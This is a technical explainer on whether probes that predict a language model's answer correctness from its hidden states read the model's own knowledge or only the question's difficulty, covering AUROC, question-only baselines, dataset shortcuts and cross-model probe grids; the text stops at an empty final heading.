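# Testing whether a probe that predicts a language model's correctness reads that model's knowledge or the difficulty of the question

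## What the probe predicts and why its success is ambiguous

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually answers factual questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, so researchers have looked inside the network for signs that an answer will be wrong. At every layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state or activation. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from that vector. A pre-generation correctness probe uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model starts answering, to predict whether the answer will be correct.

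Such probes predict correctness better than chance on many models and question sets, but it is much less clear what information they use. The hidden state might carry information about what this particular model knows, or little more than a good description of the question, which an outsider could also use to tell that the question is hard.

### Building a probe

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method. The researchers give the model each question after three worked examples, which keep the answer format consistent, and save the hidden state at the question's last token. Each token's state can draw on all the text before it, so this one can summarise the whole question. The model then answers at temperature 0, meaning it always picks the most probable next token, and the researchers check its answer against a reference. Each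 question yields a vector h and a label, correct or wrong. The questions are open-ended, to keep lucky guesses out of the labels, and the researchers chose datasets of medium difficulty for the models so that there would be many correct and many wrong answers.

The classifier can be very plain. Average the vectors of the correctly answered questions, average those of the wrongly answered ones, and take the difference:

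w = μ_correct − μ_wrong

The score of a new question is the projection of its hidden state on this direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where μ = ½ (μ_correct + μ_wrong)

A high score means that h lies towards the questions that the model got right. The method worked about as well with 2,560 labelled trivia questions as with 48,540, so it needs little data. Many other studies use logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the vector and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The experimenter also has to pick a layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried every second or fourth layer on 10,000 questions reserved for this choice, and the best ones were typically between the middle and the end of the network. The probe must be tested on questions that it was not trained on.

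### Measuring success with AUROC

The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick at random one question that the model answered correctly and one that it answered wrongly. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives the first a higher score than the second, with a tie counting as one half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (correct questions × wrong questions)

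Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy can make a useless probe look good. If a model is right 80% of the time, a probe that outputs "correct" for every question is 80% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every question the same score. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off between high and low scores. It does not measure whether the model is right on 70% of the questions that score 0.7.

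It also pools all pairs of questions, including pairs that have nothing in common. This matters a good deal for what follows.

### How far the topic alone can go

Suppose that a model faces 500 geography questions and gets 400 right (80%), then faces 500 questions on medieval history and gets 150 right (30%). Now take a predictor that receives only the topic. It gives every geography question the same high score and every history question the same low one. With 550 correct and 450 wrong answers there are 247,500 pairs to count:

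| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | History | 400 × 350 = 140,000 | 1 | 140,000 |
| Geography | Geography | 400 × 100 = 40,000 | ½ | 20,000 |
| History | History | 150 × 350 = 52,500 | ½ | 26,250 |
| History | Geography | 150 × 100 = 15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | All | 247,500 | | 186,250 |

Dividing 186,250 by 247,500 gives an AUROC of 0.75. The predictor cannot distinguish between geography questions, yet it does about as well as many published probes, including those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which score 0.73 to 0.83 on trivia.

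Success rates are also uneven in real datasets. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes a "domain shortcut" in ParaRel, a set of short factual queries. The success rate of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B on ParaRel varies sharply between domains, with rates skewed towards 0 or 1. A probe can use this pattern to predict correctness by recognising what a question is about.

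Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, wrote 784 questions in three categories: well-known facts, obscure facts, and facts from after the model's training data end. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% of them correctly. By the counting method above, a predictor given only the category would reach an AUROC of about 0.68. Kazei instead compared predictors by accuracy and found that using the hidden states added about 3 percentage points or less over the best of four predictors that did not use them, which is within the noise. For Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, however, the margin was 21 to 25 points on samples from two public trivia collections, well above Qwen's margin on the same collections. Whether a probe reads knowledge or question difficulty therefore has to be tested separately for each model, and a raw probe score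 is not enough to settle it.

### Two explanations of a high score

One explanation for the probe's success is shared difficulty, meaning whatever makes a question easy or hard for models in general and can be read from the question without access to the model under test, such as an obscure subject, a long chain of steps or ambiguous wording. The other is a model-specific signal, meaning information in this model's hidden states about its own success that other models' representations of the question do not supply. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that the two are easy to confuse in a footnote to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, where they contrast "how hard is this question in general?" with "do I know the answer to this?"

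Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares the problem to a teacher who predicts failure on every hard exercise and is often right without watching the student. In Kirin's data, a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities that the model gave its own tokens. But on 1,164 further puzzles, those probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, before the model answered, a baseline of four difficulty features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every hidden-state probe under transfer to other data.

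In Kirin, the model answered each puzzle several times, so a correct answer could be compared with a wrong answer to the same puzzle. The probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, which difficulty cannot explain because both answers are to the same puzzle. A pre-generation probe cannot be tested this way, because the hidden state at the end of the question is the same whichever answer the model goes on to sample. The probe therefore gives only one score per question, and experimenters have to separate difficulty from knowledge by other means.

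### The split into a question part and a model part

Two papers write the two explanations into their notation. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, treat the hidden state as a combination of two components:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public component holds features of the question that any model could extract, such as its domain and the kinds of people or places in it. The private component holds states specific to this model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact from memory. Seo and colleagues make much the same division, which they write as s = s_Q ∪ s_M, with Q for the question and M for the model.

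This split is an assumption, which Ashuach and colleagues say they "posit". A hidden state of LLaMA-3-8B is 4,096 numbers, none labeled as belonging to either component, so the evidence for a private component comes from comparing how well different predictors do. Some information is also hard to assign to one component. Fame, for example, could plausibly belong to either, because questions about a famous person are easier for models in general and this model is more likely to have learned the answers.

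The difference between two AUROCs measures what the hidden states add to a particular baseline on a particular mix of questions, not the size of the private component. Seo and colleagues assume that the contributions of the two parts roughly add up, so they subtract the performance of a question-only baseline from that of the probe. The baseline receives only the question's text or an embedding of it (a vector summarising its meaning). In the toy example, a probe that keeps the topic order and also ranks 70% of the same-topic pairs correctly has an overall AUROC of 0.83. Subtracting the topic-only figure leaves 0.07, although the probe is 0.20 above guessing within each topic. Even that 0.20 might be shared difficulty, since some capitals are better known than others.

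One result gives some reason to expect the public component to be large. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) used one Qwen model's activations on a prompt to forecast the average activations of a newer Qwen model and of Google's Gemma 4 while they answered. These forecasts were only slightly worse than forecasts from those models' own activations. The experiment did not test predictions of correctness, but it suggests that much of the information in one model's activations is also available from another's.

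The private component, if there is one, could be familiarity with the subject of the question rather than knowledge of the answer. It could also be a kind of confidence. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) read the model's states after it had answered and found that directions fitted to correctness often followed the model's own verdict on its answer when that verdict was wrong.

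### What the labels teach, and what the hidden states add

A probe that predicts this model's successes better than another's is not necessarily reading the model. Suppose the toy example includes a second model with the opposite profile, 30% on geography and 80% on medieval history. A topic-only predictor trained on the second model's labels will rank history first and again reach 0.75, while the first model's predictor will fall to 0.25 on the second model, well below guessing. Each predictor fits its own model without using hidden states, because all the model-specific information comes from the labels.

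Any predictor that trains on a model's graded answers can learn that model's profile of strong and weak topics. The useful question is therefore what the model's hidden states add once a rival predictor has the same labels. This calls for a few terms. The target model is the one whose correctness the experimenter wants to predict, and the source model is the one whose hidden states the probe reads. In a self-probe they are the same model. An external probe predicts the target's correctness from another model's hidden states or embeddings, and Ashuach and colleagues train both kinds on the target's labels. The self-probe advantage, which they call the "premium gap", is

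self-probe advantage = AUROC of the self-probe − AUROC of the best external probe

The "assessors" of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are external probes in this sense. They train on a target model's graded answers, but their only input is OpenAI text embeddings of the questions. On trivia, they beat the hidden-state direction for five of the six models. This means that the models' labels and a good representation of the question were together enough to match the hidden states on that test, not that the six models are interchangeable.

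### Why it matters which explanation is right

A model-specific signal matters most to a warning system when the target model differs from other models. Suppose the target hasn't learned a fact that most models know. A predictor of general difficulty will rate the question as easy, and the user will get no warning. If the self-probe also reads general difficulty, it will fail on the same questions, even if its average score is high.

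For other uses, a probe that reads only shared difficulty may be enough. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used pre-generation probes to send each question to a suitable model from a pool, and matched the best single model on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, at up to 70% lower cost. The paper compared its probes with word statistics, question length and human difficulty ratings, but not with external probes, which read other models' activations and might have done as well. Someone who only wants to save money need not care whether a probe reads the model's knowledge or the question's difficulty, and might prefer an external probe because it also works for models whose activations are not available to outsiders.

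This ambiguity matters much more for claims about self-knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues borrow the idea of privileged access from philosophy, where it means knowledge of one's own states that an observer cannot fully recover. A high AUROC is not evidence of privileged access if an observer with the same labels gets the same score. If the self-probe scored higher than the observer, that would be some evidence that the model contains such information, but it would not show that the model uses it, as Kirin points out about probes of this kind.

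Several tests try to separate the explanations. A positive result in any of them counts against one rival and leaves others standing.

| Test | Explanation that a positive result counts against | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the self-probe with a question-only baseline | Topic, length, wording and whatever else the baseline picks up account for the whole score | A better reader of the question might pick up more |
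| Compare it with external probes | Another model's view of the question, plus the target's labels, would do as well | The target may just represent questions better; a tie may hide a signal, since models often succeed on the same questions |
| Score both on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model gets right and the other wrong | The other model's own success serves as a stand-in for the target's | These questions are fewer and less typical |
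| Correct for average difficulty, using many models or human ratings | The probe follows a general ranking from easy to hard | The target's strong and weak topics, which the labels also teach |
| Compare known and unknown facts about the same subject | The probe reads familiarity with the subject | Facts about one subject also differ in difficulty |
| Teach the model new facts, or remove old ones by further training (unlearning), then apply a frozen probe, one trained before the change and left unaltered | The probe reads only the question, whose text is the same before and after | Training can shift hidden states for reasons other than the gain or loss of a fact |

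## Measuring how far the question alone predicts success

The simplest control for shared difficulty is the question-only baseline, a classifier trained on the same correctness labels as the self-probe but with only the question text as input.

### Building the baseline

The comparison starts from the same labelled questions and saved hidden states as any pre-generation probe, and takes four further steps:

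1. Divide the questions into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Pass each question's text through an encoder, a network that turns text into an embedding.
3. Train one classifier on the hidden states and another on the embeddings, with the same training questions and labels. Use the validation set for remaining choices, such as the layer.
4. Compute both AUROCs on the same test questions.

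The choice of encoder matters a lot. Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to predict the successes of a model with 8 billion parameters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a commercial OpenAI model that turns each question into 3,072 numbers. Ashuach and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is about as large as the models whose success it was used to predict.

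A weak encoder in the question-only baseline makes the self-probe look better than it should. The crudest baseline uses only the length of the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's code will be correct. A self-probe could beat that baseline just by detecting the topic. A small sentence encoder will also detect the topic, but it may miss that one question is about a famous footballer and another about an obscure one. The target model's hidden state might reflect that difference, and so might any other large model's, but the comparison would count it as the target's self-knowledge.

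Results with the 8-billion-parameter encoder fit this worry. Ashuach and colleagues found that self-probes had only a small advantage over it on factual questions and none on mathematics. Seo and colleagues' probe beat sBERT by about 0.10 AUROC on Mintaka and HotpotQA, two factual datasets that both papers used. The choice of encoder may not explain all of this difference, because Ashuach and colleagues averaged over all the layers they probed, including early ones, while Seo and colleagues picked the layer that did best on the validation set.

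An encoder of that size may well have learned many of the facts itself, which is a problem if the goal is a baseline with no factual knowledge. It is less of a problem if the goal is to find a signal specific to the target model, since knowledge that another model shares is not specific to the target.

The classifier trained on the embeddings matters too. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small sets of yes-or-no rules, the embeddings' AUROC on trivia rose by 4 to 9 points, depending on the target model. With the trees, the embeddings beat the hidden-state direction for all six models, by 3 to 11 points. The comparison is uneven because the direction is a much simpler classifier, but it shows how far a self-probe's apparent advantage can depend on the effort put into the baseline.

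### Shortcuts in the datasets

Seo and colleagues call the score of their sBERT baseline the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. For LLaMA-3-8B, it was 0.83 on ParaRel, 0.67 on Mintaka, 0.70 on HotpotQA, and between 0.68 and 0.70 on three other datasets. A network that is probably too small to store most of the answers can therefore score about 0.7 on a typical dataset of this kind. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were similar, at 0.86 on ParaRel, 0.66 on Mintaka and 0.64 on HotpotQA.

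Besides the uneven success rates between topics, the paper traces these scores to several other regularities in the questions, including incomplete answer keys. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that replies "mathematics" is marked wrong. The same happens with other people who worked in several fields, so a classifier can learn to give every "field of work" question a low score. It will then predict the marks better without detecting any gap in the model's knowledge.

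The type of question also helps predict success. LLaMA-3-8B got 73% of Mintaka's yes-or-no questions right, compared with 55% of those that ask for a person, place or other entity and 40% of those that ask for a number. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, so recognising the format improves a predictor's accuracy. Language models also tend to get questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?" wrong, because they handle time poorly.

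The self-probe can use all of these shortcuts too. The hidden state at the end of a question reflects whether the question asks for a date or a yes-or-no answer, and training on correctness labels rewards the probe for using that information. Seo and colleagues suspect that other shortcuts remain undiscovered, so they measure the total effect with an encoder rather than removing shortcuts one by one.

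### What happens when the topics are new

Some shortcuts are easy to remove. Seo and colleagues dropped yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka and comparison questions from HotpotQA, which ask for either a yes or no or a choice between two options. They also used different topics for training and testing. On ParaRel, for example, they trained the classifiers on 15 domains and tested them on 16 others. The table also includes their own dataset, Explain, which asks for descriptive answers about a person, book, place or event.

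| Dataset and version | sBERT baseline | Self-probe | Difference in points | Share of remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 6 | 35% |
| ParaRel, separate topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 13 | 30% |
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 10 | 31% |
| Mintaka, fewer question types | 0.64 | 0.76 | 12 | 32% |
| Mintaka, fewer types and separate topics | 0.62 | 0.73 | 11 | 29% |
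| HotpotQA, original | 0.70 | 0.81 | 10 | 35% |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 18 | 40% |
| Explain, original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 15 | 50% |
| Explain, separate topics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 17% |

The differences in the table are calculated from the paper's AUROCs and do not always match the differences it reports. For the original Mintaka, for example, the paper reports 8.5 points, but the scores differ by 10.4. It also reports two baselines for the original HotpotQA, 0.70 in one place and 0.68 in another, and the second is the same as the HaluEval figure.

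On ParaRel, both predictors lose a lot when the topics are new, but the baseline loses more, so the difference grows from 6 to 13 points. Seo and colleagues conclude that the probe makes more use of information about the model once the shortcuts are gone. But a baseline at 0.83 leaves only 17 points to gain, while a baseline at 0.58 leaves 42. Ashuach and colleagues allow for this with a second measure, the share of the remaining gap that the self-probe closes:

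gap closed = (AUROC of the self-probe − AUROC of the baseline) / (1 − AUROC of the baseline)

By this measure, the self-probe's advantage shrinks from 35% to 30% on ParaRel and hardly changes on Mintaka. On Explain, the advantage falls on either measure, so new topics do not always favour the hidden states. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that probes generalise poorly when answers are long.

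Separating the topics also changed the test questions. The original ParaRel test used the 15 training domains, where the model answered 54% of the questions correctly, and the stricter test used the other 16, where it answered 60% correctly. Both scores could have fallen partly because the new questions are harder for any predictor to rank. A cleaner design would keep the test questions fixed and change only the training topics.

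Even then, training and testing on separate topics would remove only the cues specific to a topic. A predictor trained on questions about books and films can learn that the model tends to answer questions about little-known subjects incorrectly, then apply the same rule to questions about politics.

The result also depends on the measure. On HotpotQA without comparison questions, the probe beats sBERT by 18 points in AUROC but by only 0.3 points in accuracy (76.3% against 76.0%). Accuracy is a poor guide here because the model answers 71% of these questions wrong, so always predicting "wrong" would be 71% accurate.

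Seo and colleagues also tested a much narrower signal from the target model. They instructed it to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On the original ParaRel, this score reached 0.69 and the probe reached 0.89, but with new topics the score reached 0.73 and the probe 0.70. They argue that a single number can hold little detail about a question and so mostly reflects the model. That may be partly right, but a single number can still reflect a question's difficulty, because an easy question will tend to make any model confident.

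### Why subtracting AUROCs can mislead

Seo and colleagues subtract AQE from the probe's score to isolate the model's contribution. With s_Q and s_M again for the question part and the model part, and A for the performance of a classifier that reads them, the subtraction is

A(s_M) ≈ A(s_Q, s_M) − A(s_Q)

This can't hold literally for AUROC. If each part predicts no better than chance, each has an AUROC of 0.5, and so do the two combined, but the formula gives the model part a score of 0. The result makes more sense as a gain over the baseline than as an AUROC, but the gain still depends on the baseline's AUROC.

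A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that each part gives a bell-shaped score with the same spread for correct and wrong answers, and that the two scores are independent within each group. Let z be the point on the standard bell curve that has a share of the curve equal to the AUROC below it, so that guessing gives z = 0. The best combination of the two scores then satisfies

z²(both) = z²(question) + z²(model)

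For example, a model part with an AUROC of 0.70 on its own would add 3 points to a question part that scores 0.83, bringing it to 0.86, but 13 points to one that scores 0.58, bringing it to 0.71. The model part is equally strong in both cases, so the growing difference on ParaRel need not mean that the probe had begun to use more information about the model. This problem is well known in medical statistics, where *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes that a promising new marker often adds little to AUROC, especially when the existing predictors already score high.

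The method also assumes that sBERT captures all the relevant information in the question. If sBERT misses some, the baseline is too low and the estimate of the model's contribution is too high. This seems the most likely failure with an encoder of only 22.7 million parameters, particularly for subtle clues such as how well known a name is.

Another assumption is that sBERT has no relevant knowledge. If its knowledge overlaps with the target's, the baseline is too high and the estimate is too low. Subtracting this shared knowledge is correct, however, for the narrower question of whether the signal is specific to the target.

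The probe can also fail to use question information that the baseline does use, which again makes the estimate too low. The estimate can even be negative, as it would be for the trivia results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, where decision trees on embeddings beat the hidden-state direction for every model. A negative number cannot be the amount of model-specific information in a hidden state. Because some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, all by unknown amounts, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the model's contribution.

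### Adding the hidden states to the baseline

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a better way to measure what the hidden states add. The method compares a classifier trained on the baseline's input alone with one trained on that input joined to the hidden state. The difference in their performance is the hidden state's contribution, so the hidden state is no longer penalized for lacking information that the baseline already supplies.

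In the paper's example, ordinary subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech decayed in the later layers of RoBERTa, an older language model. The joint method showed that only the information already available from the word itself decayed, while the rest lasted into deeper layers.

Hewitt and colleagues measure the contribution in bits rather than AUROC. With Y for the label, B for the baseline's input and h for the hidden state,

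contribution of h = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h)

where H is the uncertainty about the label that remains after the best classifier of a chosen type, such as a linear one, has used the inputs. The restriction to a type is essential. The model computes its hidden state from the text of the question, so a predictor with no limit on its complexity could do the same computation from the text, and the hidden state would add nothing. Any claim that hidden states "add information" to a question is therefore relative to a particular encoder and a particular type of classifier.

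The same rule applies in medicine. To test whether a new marker improves a prediction, *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* compares the established markers with the established markers plus the new one, rather than with the new one alone. Seo and colleagues start from a formula of this kind, taken from Shapley analysis, a method for dividing a result among its causes. They then use the probe's score in place of the score of a joint predictor, assuming that the hidden state already contains everything about the question that sBERT would supply.

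Kirin combined 24,576 hidden-state numbers with a handful of simple features, but the features kept almost no weight, so the joint probe scored about the same as one that read only the hidden states. Compressing the hidden states before adding the features fixed this. The hidden states then added about 0.05 AUROC to a baseline that included six question features. These hidden states came from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, so the figure does not carry over directly to a pre-generation probe.

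### Does better transfer show self-knowledge?

To rule out shortcuts in another way, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and applied it without retraining to very different questions. A probe that had learned quirks of the trivia set should have failed on those questions. They also trained a probe on question embeddings and tested it the same way. They repeated the experiment for six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

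| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Embeddings with logistic regression | Direction's lead in points, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | −6 to +7 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | +6 to +13 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | +7 to +22 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | −4 to +20 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | +29 to +51 |
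| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | −7 to +2 |

Outside trivia, the direction usually predicts correctness better than the embeddings do. The exception is GSM8K, where neither works and asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage did no better. According to the paper's text, the direction leads the best of the other methods by 10–22 points on birth years, 5–18 on cities and 4–15 on medals. But the AUROCs in its results table give leads of 6–12, 7–22 and −4 to +11 points, so the lead is consistent on birth years and cities but less reliable on medals.

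The directions that failed on GSM8K were trained on other datasets. When the researchers trained and tested directions on the same dataset, they did reasonably well on every one. The directions from the smaller datasets mostly pointed in unrelated ways, and the researchers accept that some of them probably capture cues specific to their dataset. Hidden-state probes can therefore learn shortcuts, just as embedding classifiers do.

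Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the comparison with embeddings that the hidden states contain "a genuine, transferable signal of self-competence". The results don't establish this, partly because the two methods differ in more than their input. The direction is the difference between two averages, while the embeddings went into more flexible classifiers, and the most flexible ones transferred worst. Decision trees were the best predictors on trivia, but on birth years they scored 7 to 12 points lower than logistic regression on the same embeddings, a gap about as large as the direction's whole lead there. Using the difference between averages on the embeddings too would have shown how much of that lead came from the method's simplicity.

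More fundamentally, an embedding is a weak substitute for another language model. Any large model's hidden states may reflect how well known a person or place is, in a form that carries over from trivia to birth years better than an embedding does. Consistent with this, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and its lowest-scoring were those of the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. Darwin's birth year is probably easier than Carter's for most models. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" also had very low scores, possibly because the direction tracks the model's own confidence, or because models give that reply most often on obscure subjects.

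The obvious control is to train a direction on a second model's hidden states, using the first model's correctness labels from trivia, and test it on the same new questions. If it transferred as well as the direction from the first model's own hidden states, the lead over embeddings would not be evidence of self-knowledge. Neither the main experiments nor those in the appendix include this control. The appendix varies the layer, the amount of training data, the training dataset and the classifier on the embeddings, but the OpenAI embedding is still the only representation of the question from outside the model.

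### A checklist for splits and baselines

1. Accept every correct answer when grading, and remove questions whose answer keys are incomplete. Otherwise both predictors can learn which kinds of question have bad keys.
2. Report the success rate for each topic and question type, along with the AUROC of a predictor that receives only those two labels.
3. Keep rewordings of the same question on one side of the split, so that neither classifier can succeed by remembering an individual item.
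4. Test on familiar and unfamiliar topics, but hold the test questions fixed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do this across datasets: they train either on trivia or on the test dataset's own training questions, then score both versions on identical held-out questions.
5. Try several encoders, including one about as large as the target, and compare the self-probe with the best of them. Use the same types of classifier on hidden states and embeddings, with equal effort in tuning.
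6. Fit every preparatory step on the training data alone. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does this when it removes prompt length from the hidden states: it predicts each of 2,560 numbers from the length by linear regression and keeps only the remainder. The correction removes only straight-line effects, so it is still worth reporting length as a baseline of its own.
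7. Report the baseline, the self-probe and a joint predictor, and compress the hidden states before joining them to a short list of features.
8. Put an interval around the difference itself by resampling the test questions and recomputing both AUROCs each time. Two separate intervals can overlap even when one predictor is reliably better, because both face the same easy and hard questions.

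## Training probes on one model to predict another

A language model of similar ability to the target is a stronger baseline for the self-probe than a sentence encoder, because it has probably learned many of the same facts as the target.

### The source-by-target grid

With several models, the comparisons between self-probes and external probes form a square grid:

1. Give the same questions to every model, and grade the answers. This produces one list of labels per model.
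2. Save every model's hidden states at the end of each question.
3. For each pair of models, train a probe on the first model's hidden states (the source) with the second model's labels (the target). Use the same training questions throughout.
4. Compute each probe's AUROC on the same held-out questions.

Pairing each of three source models with each of three target models gives a grid of nine probes. The self-probes lie on the diagonal, where source and target are the same model, and the other six cells hold external probes. All the probes for one target use the same training labels and test questions, so they differ only in which model's hidden states they read. Filling the grid takes little compute because each model processes the questions only once and the probes are small. A commercial model can also be a target, but only for external probes.

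### Why each cell needs its own probe

The weights of a probe trained on model A only make sense in A's activation space, so the probe can't be applied directly to model B. A large weight on the 500th number in the activation vector is useful only if that number carries the same information in B, and nothing about training two networks separately makes their activations line up this way. Shuffling the order of the numbers throughout a network, and rearranging its weights to match, would produce a model that gives exactly the same answers. A probe trained before the shuffle would then fail, although the model's knowledge had not changed.

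The problem remains even when the two models' vectors have the same length. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B have the same vector length and number of layers, but a given position in one model's vectors does not correspond to the same position in the other's.

The best place to read the hidden state also varies. For every probe, Lugoloobi and colleagues use cross-validation to choose the layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty on large weights. They choose the position from among the last tokens of the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the model's turn begins, and this text differs between model families. A probe's failure to transfer between two separately trained models is therefore not evidence that either model has self-knowledge.

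Direct transfer can work between checkpoints, which are saved versions of one network from different points in its training. Light further training starts from the old weights and usually leaves most of the activation space in place, so a frozen probe can still give meaningful scores. Fitting a second probe on the later checkpoint is a useful check. If it works and the frozen one does not, the information is still there but in a different form.

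### The first two-by-two experiment

The design goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, who compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and roughly equal ability. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

The researchers called the models A and B and recorded how often each one answered TriviaQA questions correctly. They then trained four predictors, starting from A and from B with A's record, and from A and from B with B's record. Each predictor received only the question. These were not probes in the strict sense, because the training adjusted the weights of the whole network. The AUROCs were:

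| Predictor built from | Predicting A's correctness | Predicting B's correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

On A's answers, the predictor built from A scores 0.8633 and the one built from B scores 0.8631, a negligible difference of 0.0002. On B's answers, the predictor built from B scores 0.8717 and the one built from A scores 0.8460, a difference of 0.0257. On average, the predictor built from the answering model scores about 0.013 higher. Kadavath and colleagues described the result as "mixed but encouraging".

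A simple way to interpret such a grid is to treat each score as a sum:

AUROC(source, target) = strength of the source + predictability of the target + own-model bonus (only if source and target are the same)

Subtracting two scores for the same target cancels out the target's predictability. Each model is the insider once and the outsider once, so averaging the result over both targets also cancels out the strength of the sources and leaves only the bonus.

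On this reading, B is the stronger source by 0.013 for either target, and each model has a bonus of 0.013 when it predicts itself. The two effects cancel out for A's answers and add up to 0.026 for B's. But the same four scores would also fit if the sources were equally strong and only B had a bonus. Four scores are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and the published scores have no error margins.

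Even a real bonus may not reflect self-knowledge. Suppose B is the model that trained on the web text. It may have learned to distinguish many obscure names that A hardly ever saw, and its correct answers may depend on those names. A probe on a third model trained on the same text might then predict B's correctness as well as a probe on B does.

### Why the comparison must stay within one target

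Comparing one predictor's scores across target models does not show whether a model is better at predicting itself, because the scores use different labels and some models are easier to predict than others. The predictor built from A scores 0.8633 on A and 0.8460 on B, but the gap could exist because A is easier to predict.

A model can be better at predicting its own correctness than other models' correctness simply because its own is easier to predict. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked five models to judge their own and each other's correctness, without training them for the task. Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.633 on itself and 0.506 to 0.553 on the others. The other four judges also scored highest on Mistral-7B, with AUROCs of 0.736 to 0.844. Mistral-7B was therefore the easiest target, and all four predicted its correctness better than it did.

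The calculation for two models extends to any complete square grid. Every model appears once on the diagonal as a source and once as a target, and equally often in the remaining cells, so

own-model bonus = average of the diagonal − average of all other cells

In the grid of five models, this gives 0.685 − 0.694 = −0.009, so there is no sign of an own-model bonus.

### Probes on frozen hidden states

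Ashuach and colleagues ran the experiment with real probes on unmodified models. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B as both sources and targets, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B as an additional source. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K).

The researchers took the hidden state at the question's last token from every fifth layer. They trained logistic regression probes on these states, then repeated the experiments with small neural networks (MLPs), which can pick up patterns that logistic regression misses. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the questions into ten parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other nine, so no probe scores a question it was trained on. The main results average the AUROC over the layers.

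On the full test sets, the self-probes had no general advantage. Probes trained on another model did about as well as the self-probes on the factual questions for two of the three models, and in mathematics for all three. The MLPs led to the same conclusion.

In an appendix, the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B as both a source and a target. The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best probe on another model:

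| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 | −0.020 |

On MATH, the differences at the best layers ranged from −0.016 to +0.004. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that no model has a reliable advantage on the full sets, but all three of Gemma's positive differences on factual questions are significant by their test. The test probably overstates significance, because it treats the ten folds as independent even though any two training sets share most of their questions.

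The small negative numbers also need careful interpretation, because the self-probe is compared with the best of several external probes. Even if all the sources were equally informative, chance would usually raise the best external score a little, so the self-probe would tend to come out slightly behind. Adding more sources would widen this gap.

### A better reader of questions, or self-knowledge?

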